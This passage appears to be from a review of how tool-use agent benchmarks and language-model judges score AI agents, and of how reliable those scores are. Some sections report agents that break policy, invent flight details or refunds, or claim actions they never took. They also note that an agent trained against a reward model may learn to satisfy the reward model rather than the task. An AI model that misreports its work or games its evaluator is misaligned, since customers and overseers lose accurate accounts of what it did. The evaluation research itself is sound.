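On the original airline tasks, the models score within six points of each other, too close to rank them reliably with only 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 leads Qwen3-Thinking by 20 points. The errors evidently lowered some scores more than others. A model that follows the policy closely may lose more when the reference solution violates it. Because the corrections changed the instructions as well as the solutions, the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the checks.

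Other groups found similar problems. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists a cleaned version that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The rest had wrong passenger details, reference solutions that break the policy, ambiguous instructions or requests involving past dates. Sierra, the benchmark's developer, has since accepted many corrections from outsiders, including Amazon and Anthropic. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before and after these fixes are not comparable, even for tasks that kept the same number.

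### When the agent uses a substitute tool

τ²-bench gives the agent 12 or 13 tools in each of these domains, and usually only one of them can make a given change. In a large library, a retriever may return a different tool that does the job just as well, and the run then leaves a different trace. Suppose that the user wants to book the flights to Tokyo, the reference solution uses Flight, and the agent makes an equally good booking with CheapFlight.

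| Check | Verdict on the CheapFlight booking |
|---|---|
| Matching the calls | Fails, because the tool's name differs |
| Comparing the end state | Fails if CheapFlight keeps its own records or stores different fields |
| Searching for text | Fails if the required text is Flight's fare or booking number |
| Separate conditions | Passes if they test the traveller, route and dates in either tool's records |

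Missing labels are again a problem for the first three checks, because the reference solution relies on the annotated tools. Zhu and colleagues often found equivalent tools when they relabelled ToolRet, so this could affect many runs. It would favour retrievers trained on the annotations, which are more likely to return the tool that the reference solution uses.

Substitute tools that only look things up cause less trouble. If the agent checks the weather with a different service, the database still matches, although a required text might not. The agent in the audit of τ²-bench had little opportunity to use substitutes, so the same type of check could have higher error rates than the audit found on a benchmark with thousands of tools. None of these audits varied the retriever, so the size of the effect is unknown.

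Comparing end states can work for agents that retrieve their tools when the library has few equivalent tools. In Sierra's τ-Banking tasks, the agent searches 698 company documents and often has to identify tools that only those documents mention. A database check tests whether, for example, the agent froze the right card. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, passed about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. A simulated bank probably offers only one way to freeze a card, so a reference state is much more reliable there than it would be for competing flight services.

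In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed their checks from the start to accept different routes to a solution. For example, an agent that audits an expense claim can read the total on a receipt by looking at the image, running text recognition or writing a script. Comparing its steps with a single reference sequence would penalise two of these methods. For each of 191 tasks, several people independently worked out solutions, which the researchers merged into a graph of facts and intermediate results. A program then tests whether the agent obtained each fact, whichever tool it used. A separate program checks whether the final result is acceptable, so an agent can pass without following the whole graph.

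Building and running the benchmark cost about $12,000, or $63 per task. The graphs contain an average of 62 facts and results per task, so describing success without prescribing the steps takes considerable work. All agents used the same 27 general-purpose tools. With a library of thousands, whoever writes the graphs would also have to know where each substitute tool stores its results.

### The right result by the wrong steps

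A check that ignores the route can accept a run that no company would want. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark's check but breaks a rule or misleads the customer along the way. They ran three models on τ-bench four times per task and had GPT-5 judge each run on six further points:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
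- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each of the six points is scored 1 or 0. The new score is the original verdict multiplied by all six, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail.

| Model and domain | Original pass rate | Pass rate without violations | Passes with a violation |
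|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral scores seven points higher than Kimi under the original scoring but eleven points lower under the stricter scoring. On airline tasks, Mistral scores 40% under the original scoring, barely above the 38% for an agent that does nothing, although the two may not pass the same tasks.

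Most of these violations don't show up in the database. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain, and forbidden actions accounted for 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. The rest were mostly false statements. Mistral's replies included invented flight details and miscalculated refunds. After a customer agreed to an action, GPT-5 sometimes replied that it would take the action but never made the tool call. When the reference solution breaks the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking it too, so some corrupt successes may be due to errors in the benchmark.

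The reading confirmed 94 to 95% of the corrupt successes, so the judge raised few false alarms. It did not measure how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. The score also treats all violations alike, so an agent that misdescribes a baggage rule in passing gets the same zero as one that issues a forbidden refund. The table is good evidence that passing runs often contain errors, but the 27 to 78% range does not measure how many passes harmed a customer.

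Cao and colleagues also found tasks in which τ-bench's own checks contradict each other. A language assertion accepts an alternative solution, but the database comparison rejects it because the solution changes the database. In some conversations, the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the chat in the same message. The agent had no chance to act, and it passed because the database was unchanged.

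*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether each call could run when the agent made it. A prefix, the first *k* calls of a run, is executable if every call in it uses an available tool, has valid arguments, satisfies the tool's preconditions and refers only to values that already exist. A program tests this without a language model or a reference solution.

They gave GPT-5.4 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL v3 and had it write a plan and then follow it. It reached the right outcome in 94% of the runs, but only 47% of the runs were executable from start to finish. Let *q* be the share of fully executable runs, *s* the success rate among them and *r* the success rate among the others. Then

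overall success = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

Even if every fully executable run succeeded (*s* = 1), *r* would be (0.94 − 0.47)/0.53, or about 0.89, so at least about 89% of the runs with an invalid call still ended in success. When a language model checked the plan before the agent followed it, 94% of the runs were fully executable.

An invalid call is much less serious than a forbidden refund. An agent that gets the year wrong in its first call for the Tokyo flights can correct it and still find the right ones. But the run doesn't count as fully executable, and its executable share is zero because the first error came at the first call. Failing every such run would create many false fails. The measure is more useful as a second score beside the pass rate, particularly where failed calls cost money or cause delays.

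Executability is useful for comparing retrievers because it gives substitute tools full credit. A call to CheapFlight counts as executable if the service can carry it out, whichever tool the annotators had in mind. But an agent that makes valid calls for the wrong city also gets full credit, so executability can't replace a check on the outcome.

### Conditions first and a judge second

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark called Tool-Veritas as a remedy for the errors in their audit. Its main check consists of separate conditions on the state of a test environment, for example that a certain file exists or that the calendar contains a certain event. The conditions run after every turn. If *g*ⱼ(*s*) is 1 when condition *j* holds in state *s* and 0 otherwise, the state passes when the product

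*g*₁(*s*) × *g*₂(*s*) × … × *g*ₘ(*s*)

equals 1, so one failed condition is enough for a fail. A language model judges only what code can't easily test, such as whether the agent confirmed the change clearly, and it cannot overturn a failed condition. An agent that writes a convincing message about a booking it never made therefore still fails. If a call produces an error, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark records repaired successes separately.

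Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and compared the code's 420 verdicts with experts' judgements. The verdicts matched the experts' judgements in 401 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, the code marked a run as failed when the experts judged it successful.

| Model | Passes according to Tool-Veritas | Passes according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
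| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

The high agreement partly reflects how easy the tasks were, since the experts passed 87% of the runs. Of the 74 runs that Tool-Veritas failed, 19 (about one in four) were good. The experts failed only 55 runs, 29 of them by Llama, so there were few opportunities for a false pass. Tool-Veritas passed none of those 55, which is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to about 6.5%.

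The errors also affected some models more than others. The experts found that Sonnet and MiniMax-M3 did equally well, but Tool-Veritas puts Sonnet four tasks ahead. They also found that GPT-4o-mini did as well as GLM-5 and Kimi, but Tool-Veritas places it behind both. An evaluator can agree with experts 95% of the time while its errors still account for most of the differences between the top five models.

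Vaghasiya and colleagues tested Tool-Veritas on tasks they had designed for it, so comparing the 95.5% with the 80% for BFCL or the 90% for τ²-bench is not a fair comparison of methods. They acknowledge that the tasks and models differ, and they present the result as support for the design, not as a ranking of benchmarks. A fairer test would involve writing such conditions for the BFCL and τ²-bench tasks in the audit and applying them to the same runs. It would be informative about retrieval only if the agent solved the task in some runs with a tool that whoever wrote the conditions had not expected.

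## Asking a language model whether the task was solved

Coded checks are hard to write for open requests such as the Tokyo trip, where the right answer changes daily and many different itineraries could be good. Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to fix one correct solution for each ToolBench request, because the services change and there are unlimited valid ways to solve a request. Having people read every run would take too long, so they used ChatGPT to evaluate the runs.

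A language model can judge whether a task was solved without a stored answer, but the judge's designers still have to choose what the model is given, which rules it applies and how to turn its verdicts into a score. Some of these choices have changed pass rates by more than ten points, a larger change than most of the differences between trained retrievers.

### ToolEval's rules

ToolBench's evaluator, ToolEval, has ChatGPT judge whether the request in each run was solvable and whether the run passes. A request counts as solvable if at least one of the tools supplied to the agent might help, and as unsolvable if, for example, all of them are irrelevant or the request contains a faulty email address. Whether the run passes depends partly on whether the agent submitted an answer or gave up.

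| Request | End of the run | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the whole request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The tools gave useful information, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | The agent tried every tool, got nothing useful and did not resolve the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The judge cannot tell | Unsure |
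| Solvable | Gave up | The agent tried every tool extensively and got nothing useful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up | The agent tried only a few tools, or had useful information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the request after all, or is a refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The agent invented a result and reported success | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | – | Pass |

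ChatGPT judges each run at least four times, and the majority decides. Voting evens out random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time.

To validate the judge, Qin and colleagues had people label runs from three combinations of agent and search method, with 300 test requests for each. ToolEval agreed with these annotators on 87.1% of the pass verdicts. This suggests that ChatGPT can apply a definition of passing, but it may be weak evidence that the definition is sound. If the annotators used the same rules, they would also have passed an agent that tried every tool, found that none worked and apologised.

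In most of the passing rows, the user gets nothing. Counting these rows as passes is defensible in a test of the agent alone, since an agent shouldn't lose credit because a service has shut down. It makes much less sense in a test of retrieval, because the retriever determines which tools the agent gets, and therefore whether the request counts as solvable.

Suppose one retriever returns three flight tools and a hotel tool for the Tokyo trip. The request is solvable and the tools return useful information, but the answer lacks the weather and the currency conversion, so the run fails. Another retriever returns four tools for football scores. Every tool is irrelevant, so the request counts as unsolvable, and the run passes when the agent gives up.

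This possibility makes one of the original ToolBench results harder to interpret. ToolLLaMA passed 66.7% of requests with annotated tools and 67.3% with the top five tools from the trained retriever. Qin and colleagues call this robust evidence that the retriever finds better substitutes for the annotated tools. But a difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence, and some of the passes with retrieved tools may have come from requests for which the retriever found nothing relevant. Substitutes probably did help on some requests, since Zhu and colleagues later found many equivalent tools in ToolRet. However, the pass rate doesn't distinguish requests solved with good substitutes from requests that were "unsolvable" because the retrieved tools were useless.

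The same problem could affect Shi and colleagues' comparison of annotated and retrieved tools. If their pass rate counted unsolvable requests as passes, it would have been inflated when retrieval was poor, and the real loss would be larger than the 11 points they measured. Hong and colleagues' comparison seems less affected, since BM25's pass rate was so low that bad retrieval evidently didn't produce many such passes.

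### The same answers with a higher pass rate

The version of ToolEval that Guo and colleagues tested for StableToolBench was looser than the written rules. It passed any answer to an unsolvable request, even an invented one, and assigned a random outcome to most unsure verdicts.

| Judge's view of the request | Answer solved | Answer unsolved | Answer unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Pass | Fail | Random |
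| Unsure | Pass | Random | Random |
| Unsolvable | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Guo and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by running GPT-3.5 Turbo three times with a single chain and three times with depth-first search. Every run used the same 200 single-tool requests and the same supplied tools.

| Run | Requests judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain, first | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
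| Single chain, second | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Single chain, third | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Depth-first search, first | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Depth-first search, second | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Depth-first search, third | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

Depth-first search has an average pass rate of 50.7%, compared with 34.0% for the single chain, but it produced only about 20 solved answers per run, compared with 18. The number of requests that the judge called unsolvable rose from 31 to 60 on average, and this increase accounts for 15 of the 17 points between the two pass rates.

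Since the requests and tools were identical, the solvability labels should have been too. Random variation in the judge probably does not explain the difference, because the lowest count with depth-first search (54) is well above the highest with a single chain (40). Something about the longer runs seems to have changed how the judge labelled the requests themselves. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, is not good enough to serve as the judge.

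The published counts also don't fully account for the pass rates. In the first run with a single chain, 23 unsolvable requests, 19 solved answers and 20 unsure verdicts add up to at most 62 passes, but a pass rate of 33.0% means 66. The judge's repeated votes may explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

This weakens the evidence for the 28-point gain that Qin and colleagues reported for depth-first search. With a better procedure, which used solvable requests, simulated replies for dead services and a stronger judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo still passed more often with the search (63.0%) than with a single chain (46.6%). In the repeated runs, the search may have had little chance to help because many of the live services were failing, or GPT-3.5 may have been unable to recognise its better answers.

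### Deciding in advance which requests are solvable

Two groups repaired the pass rate in 2024 by fixing the set of solvable requests before any agent runs. Du, Wei and Zhang, who built the AnyTool system, pointed out that a retriever could score well by returning irrelevant tools. The old pass rate was in effect

(unsolvable + solved) / all requests.

They reviewed ToolBench's requests by hand, kept those that some set of tools in the library could resolve, and had GPT-4 judge only whether the answer resolved the request. The pass rate then becomes

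solved / (solved + unsolved).

A retriever that returns football tools for the Tokyo trip now gets a fail, because the request stays solvable whatever the retriever does.

Guo and colleagues instead had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 review each request with its available tools and vote on whether it was solvable. A request needed the votes of "more than two" models, which literally means all three, although the researchers may have meant two or more. The vote left 765 of the 1,100 test requests. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge of answers, and they call the resulting measure the solvable pass rate.

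The vote removed more of the difficult requests. It kept 474 of the 600 that need a single tool (79%) but only 291 of the 500 that need several (58%). This is harmless if the removed requests really were impossible. But some may have been impossible only with the tools that came with them. A good retriever could find better tools elsewhere in the library, but the solvable pass rate excludes these requests and so wouldn't credit it for doing so. AnyTool's review considered the whole library, so it should have less of this problem, but it requires people who know the library well.

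According to the paper, answers that the judge considers solved, unsolved and unsure contribute 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively to the solvable pass rate, so a clear failure would score higher than an uncertain result. The last two values are almost certainly in the wrong order.

The paper's own results support this. Let *s* be the share of solved answers, *n* the share of unsure ones and 1 − *s* − *n* the share of unsolved ones. With the printed order, the score would be

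*s* + 0.5(1 − *s* − *n*) = 0.5 + 0.5(*s* − *n*).

ToolLLaMA's lowest score on any group of requests was 25.2%, which would mean *n* − *s* = 0.496, so the judge would have been unsure about at least half of the answers. In the six repeated runs, the older and weaker judge was unsure about only 5 to 11% of answers. If unsure answers earn 0.5 and unsolved ones 0, ToolLLaMA's score doesn't require the judge to have been unsure so often.

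With that correction the score is sensible, but it still isn't quite the share of requests that passed. An agent with 50 solved and 20 unsure answers out of 100 scores 60%, the same as one with 60 solved and none unsure.

### Choosing the better of two runs

A pass rate doesn't distinguish a barely adequate answer from an excellent one, so ToolEval also reports a win rate. The judge receives a request and two runs from different systems and picks the better run. If only one run passed, it wins automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares the runs on whether the answer contains the necessary information, whether it accurately describes what the agent did, and how well it explains any failure. The judge also compares the milestones each run reached and the number of potentially useful tools it tried. If the runs tried equally many tools, fewer redundant calls count in a run's favor.

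The number of tools an agent tries is a questionable criterion for comparing retrievers. An agent that receives Flight, CheapFlight and FlightTracker can try all three, and may beat an agent that receives only Flight even if both find the same ticket.

ToolEval's rating of which run was better matched people's in 80.3% of comparisons. Human judgment was an inconsistent standard, since Qin and colleagues found that experts often disagreed with each other. Some preferred a quick answer from a few tools, while others preferred an agent that used many to check the information.

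StableToolBench computes the win rate on its 765 solvable requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rate and the pass rate can rank two systems in opposite orders. GPT-4 Turbo with a single chain had a solvable pass rate of 53.1%, ten points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with depth-first search. But it won 71.3% of its comparisons with a common baseline, while GPT-3.5 Turbo won 64.7%. GPT-4 Turbo may write better answers on requests where both systems pass or both fail. As the judge, it may also prefer its own answers.

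### Key points for the judge to check

General rules such as "the answer resolves the request" leave much to the judge. Newer benchmarks break each task into smaller requirements, which are easier to check one at a time.

For LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues had three computer science students propose tasks, complete them with the benchmark's tools and write down the necessary steps, called key points. Three others checked the tasks and key points and merged duplicates, leaving 95 of the 300 proposed tasks. Each key point should describe a single action that someone can verify from the log of tool calls.

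A language model can also generate the key points from the task description, which would help a benchmark grow without more annotation. Mo and colleagues compare generated key points with annotated ones on a task to write a PDF report, including a word cloud, about current trends on WeChat Reading, a Chinese e-book service.

| Written by people | Generated by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Get the current trends | Generate a PDF report |
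| Generate a word cloud | Give the report the required title |
| Create a Word document | Save it in the required folder |
| Write the Word document | Summarise the current trends |
| Convert the document to PDF | Include a word cloud |

The people's key points describe how they did the task, by way of a Word document, while DeepSeek-V3's describe the result that the user asked for. Mo and colleagues consider the two lists similar apart from their order, but this difference matters for retrieval. An agent whose retriever finds a tool that writes PDFs directly satisfies every generated key point but skips several of the human ones. A strict judge might fail the run for skipping them, although a sensible one might not.

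Generated key points leave out any necessary step that the task doesn't state, because the prompt forbids the model to add one. Even so, most of the judges that Mo and colleagues tried agreed with people more often when they used generated key points than when they used human-written ones. But DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark's default judge, did better with the human-written ones.

The judge's prompt also includes a rule that a run should fail if the agent supplies a fact from its own knowledge instead of a tool call. In the Tokyo trip example, an agent that converts dollars at a rate it remembers from training would fail even if the rate were right. This rule stops retrievers from getting credit for requests that the agent answered from memory, but it also fails some answers that would have satisfied the user.

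### Claims that the answer must contain

MCP-Atlas uses a list of claims instead. Each of its 1,000 tasks has between 1 and 23 factual statements that a correct answer should contain, with an average of 4.7. For the task about a paper on advertising and a company's own campaigns, there are five:

1. the paper's title
2. its abstract
3. the fact that three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%
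4. the three starting dates
5. whether each campaign was national or international

The judge receives one claim and the agent's final answer, and decides whether the answer fulfils the claim completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). It repeats this separately for every claim. If the scores for *m* claims are *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the coverage is

*c* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*,

and the task passes if *c* is at least 0.75.

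In the example task, the user asked whether the campaigns were national or international, but an answer that leaves this out still passes with a coverage of 0.8. How strict the threshold is also depends on the number of claims. An agent that misses one of four claims entirely can still pass with exactly 0.75, but one that misses one of three fails with 0.67.

Bandi and colleagues report the results for other thresholds as well. Four of the twenty models show how much the choice can matter.

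| Model | Coverage of at least 0.50 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |

At the lenient threshold of 0.50, these models score within about one point of each other and Gemini leads, but at the strict threshold of 0.75, Muse Spark leads GPT-5.5 by 15 points. Across all twenty models, the rankings at the two thresholds are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.965. The threshold therefore matters most when comparing models with close scores, which are common among good retrievers.

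Claims suit retrieval experiments because they don't specify which tools to use, so an agent that finds the abstract through a different search service still gets full credit. The task writers also recorded a reference sequence of calls, but the benchmark uses it only to check that tasks are solvable and to diagnose failures, not to decide whether a run passes.

The drawback is that MCP-Atlas tasks had to use information that would remain valid throughout the evaluation, whereas LiveMCPBench told its task writers to make tasks time-sensitive. Most of the Tokyo trip would therefore be unsuitable for MCP-Atlas. Writing and checking each MCP-Atlas task also took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work.

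### What the judge can see

The three designs give the judge quite different evidence.

| Benchmark | Evidence about the run | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench (ToolEval) | Tool calls and final answer | General rules for passing |
| LiveMCPBench | Tool calls, tool descriptions and final answer | Key points for the task |
| MCP-Atlas | Final answer only | One claim at a time |

Judging only the answer is easier because it doesn't require following dozens of tool calls. It is also less likely to penalise an unusual but valid route. But the answer alone doesn't show whether the agent looked a fact up or guessed it. The MCP-Atlas prompt accepts numbers within 5% of the claim. If the Tokyo trip had a claim that the budget was 310,000 yen, an agent using a remembered exchange rate would pass with any amount from 294,500 to 325,500 yen.

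Guessing is probably a small problem in MCP-Atlas itself, since many answers depend on private databases that no model has memorised. A larger problem is that the judge checks only whether the answer contains the listed claims, so an answer with all five facts about the paper and the campaigns would still get full marks if it added an invented sixth.

Reading the tool calls helps a judge catch invented facts, because it can check each one against the tools' replies, but it can't tell whether those replies were true. None of these judges inspects the end state. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the tool calls and descriptions reflect what happened. If the hotel tool reports a booking but stores nothing, as one of the faulty tools in the September 2026 audit did with patient records, the judge sees a successful call. For the PDF report, the judge sees that the agent called a tool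 to write the file but can't open the file.

MCP-Atlas gives a model more evidence to diagnose failures. The model reads the agent's calls, the missed claims and the reference sequence, then assigns a cause. It attributed 9.0% of failures to choosing the wrong tool and 10.5% to using no tool. Bandi and colleagues warn that these labels may favour the task author's route, even though the prompt describes the reference as only one sufficient way to find the evidence. The labels are therefore less suitable than the pass verdicts for comparing retrievers that return different tools.

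### New judges for old benchmarks

A pass rate depends on both the agent and the judge, and researchers replace judges as newer models appear. StableToolBench changed judges within the paper. The scores below are solvable pass rates for the same four agents, all using depth-first search. The judge was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo in February 2024 and the April version in May.

| Agent | February 2024 | May 2024 |
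|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 69.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 68.1% | 63.0% |

Every score fell by 5 to 13 points, and the agent that had ranked last moved into first place. Judging the same runs repeatedly typically changed scores by only about a point. The new judge is a likely cause, but if the agents also ran again, differences in their behaviour or in the simulated replies may have contributed. Someone who compares a new agent's score with "the StableToolBench result" for GPT-4 Turbo can be off by more than 12 points, depending on which table they use.

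By 2026, the judges in use differed more. In *FitText*, Zheng and colleagues kept the 765 solvable requests but had GPT-5.4-mini judge every run eight times. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge HYSET. This difference alone means that the 84.3% for the best search method in *FitText* and the 69.7% for HYSET can't show which retriever is better, and the agents and requests differed too.

The averaging methods also differ. Guo and colleagues averaged the scores of six groups of requests, so the smallest group, with 61 requests, counts as much as the largest, with 163. Zheng and colleagues gave every request equal weight. Identical verdicts could therefore produce different pass rates under the two methods.

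GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the three agents in *FitText*, and gained the most from repeated searching. If the judge scores its own model's answers too highly, that could inflate all of that agent's scores. It would affect the gain much less, because the same model wrote the baseline's answers. It would be more of a problem if the judge gave higher scores to longer or more detailed answers, since an agent with more tools may well write them.

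A judge can also shape the system under test. *ToolOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to search for tools and use them, and reports its solvable pass rate on ToolBench. During training, a reward model read each run and rewarded the agent if it had called the required tools and answered correctly. The agent could therefore learn what such a model accepts as well as how to complete tasks. The reported 10.8% improvement over strong baselines would be more convincing if people or a quite different kind of judge confirmed it.

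The easiest way to measure the effect of a new judge is to have it grade old runs. Mo and colleagues did this for all twelve LiveMCPBench agents, replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Agent | Judged by DeepSeek-V3 | Judged by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | 77.89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.53% | 64.21% |
| GPT-5 | 52.63% | 51.58% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.21% | 31.58% |
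| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.11% | 31.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.95% | 27.37% |

The order of the twelve agents barely changed between the two judges, which Mo and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of judge does not distort the ranking. But the gaps between the agents' scores changed a lot. GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 Mini by 8 points with one judge and by 20 with the other, although both judges read the same runs. The stable ranking is reassuring for systems this far apart, but less so for retrievers, which often differ by only a few points.

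MCP-Atlas seems less sensitive to the choice of judge, perhaps because checking one claim leaves less room for interpretation. Bandi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge every answer. The average pass rates were 65.4%, 62.3% and 63.9%, respectively, and no model's score varied by more than 4.6 points between judges. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini as the judge and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6.

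Bandi and colleagues recommend that researchers name the judge and pin its exact version. This is necessary but doesn't make old and new scores comparable, particularly once a provider has withdrawn the old judge. If researchers publish their full trajectories, others can use a new judge to score the old and new runs together. Most of the expense comes from the number of verdicts. Judging 20 models on 1,000 tasks, claim by claim, took about 94,000 calls for each judge.

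## How often language-model judges are wrong

When two judges give different pass rates for the same runs, a third judge can't settle which is right, so people have to read the runs. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, which also covered the coded checks of BFCL and τ²-bench, experts read runs from two judged benchmarks. They disagreed with the judge's verdict on 29 of 95 LiveMCPBench runs (30.5%) and 12 of 89 MCP-Atlas runs (13.5%). With samples this small, the true rates could be from about 22 to 40% for LiveMCPBench and 8 to 22% for MCP-Atlas.

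Together, the judges were wrong on 22% of runs and the coded checks on 16%. LiveMCPBench's judge accounts for all of that difference, since the judge in MCP-Atlas was wrong less often than BFCL's code, which was wrong on 20% of runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't separate the judges' false passes from their false fails, so it is unclear whether the two benchmarks' scores for MiniMax-M2.7, the agent in both tests, were too high or too low.

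### What the benchmarks' authors found

In their own check of LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues had people label the runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The benchmark's default judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the human labels on 81% of Sonnet's runs and 79% of the runs overall. The published agreement rates, pass rates and F1 scores are enough to calculate how many runs the judge wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed.

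| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people both pass the run | 62 | 54 |
| Only the judge passes it (false pass) | 13 | 13 |
| Only people pass it (false fail) | 5 | 9 |
| Both fail it | 15 | 19 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Pass rate according to people | 70.5% | 66.3% |

The judge overstated both pass rates and widened Sonnet's lead from four points to eight. Its error rate was much higher on failed runs than on successful ones. It passed 26 of the 60 runs that people had marked as failures (43%), but rejected only 14 of the 130 that they had marked as passes (11%).

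An agreement rate of 81% also sounds better than it is. A judge that passed every Sonnet run without reading it would have agreed with people 70.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if both sides kept their pass rates but handed out their verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For Sonnet's runs, *p*ₑ is 0.789 × 0.705 + 0.211 × 0.295 = 0.62, so *κ* is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.50. DeepSeek-R1, the weakest judge that Mo and colleagues tried, agreed with people on 59% of these runs, which is worse than passing everything.

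Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) report much better agreement in *LiveMCP-101*, a benchmark of 101 tasks on live MCP servers, where the right answer changes over time. While the tested agent works, a second agent follows a plan that people have checked, and GPT-4.1 compares the two results and gives a score from 1 to 5. For the Tokyo trip, the judge would have an exchange rate fetched at about the same time as the agent's. Experts also scored 30 of the tasks for six models, and their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was above 0.85 for the results and above 0.78 for the trajectories.

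The live reference probably makes judging easier, but these figures are hard to compare with the audit's. Yin and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a disagreement of four. A task counts as solved only if it scores 5, so if an expert gives 5 and the judge gives 4, the verdict changes from pass to fail but kappa barely falls. The experts also followed the judge's rubric and prompts, so comparing their scores with GPT-4.1's shows whether it applies the rubric as a person would. Any flaw in the rubric affects both sets of scores.

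### Why the auditors found more errors

The two checks of LiveMCPBench differ in which model served as the judge and where their key points came from. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the benchmark with the default scorer from OpenBench, a software package for running benchmarks. That scorer uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and has a model write new key points for every run, using the human-written ones only as a fallback. Mo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 and the human-written key points.

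The weaker judge explains part of the gap. In Mo and colleagues' own test on the Claude runs, GPT-4.1 Mini agreed with people about 75% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 79%. Agreement in the audit was 69%. The rest of the gap may come from the changing key points, the different agent, stricter reviewers or chance. The audit's experts also looked at changes in the environment, so they could more easily notice when an agent reported saving a file that didn't exist.

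The 30.5% error rate therefore applies to only one way of running LiveMCPBench. For the scores Mo and colleagues published, their own figure of about 21% is the better guide.

### GPT-4 and human annotators on the same retrievers

The best evidence on which way language-model judges err when assessing retrievers comes from Hong and colleagues, who had both GPT-4 and people judge the 600 ToolBench requests in their comparison.

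| Retriever | Pass rate, GPT-4 | Pass rate, people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.2% | 15.4% | 3.8 |
| Contriever | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |
| ToolLLaMA's retriever | 64.1% | 61.8% | 2.2 |
| ToolRerank | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 |
| COLT | 63.5% | 59.4% | 4.2 |
| ToolGen | 62.3% | 59.0% | 3.3 |
| HYSET (smaller version) | 69.7% | 66.2% | 3.5 |
| HYSET (larger version) | 71.1% | 69.9% | 1.2 |

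GPT-4 gave a higher pass rate than the human judges in all eight cases. ToolRerank and ToolGen swap ranks when people judge, but their human-judged pass rates differ by only 0.7 points, with an error of about two points on each, so the swap could easily be due to chance. The other retrievers stay in the same order.

The table shows no sign that training HYSET on execution feedback led GPT-4 to overrate it more than other retrievers. GPT-4 overrated the two versions of HYSET by 3.5 and 1.2 points, and the six retrievers without such training by an average of 3.9 points.

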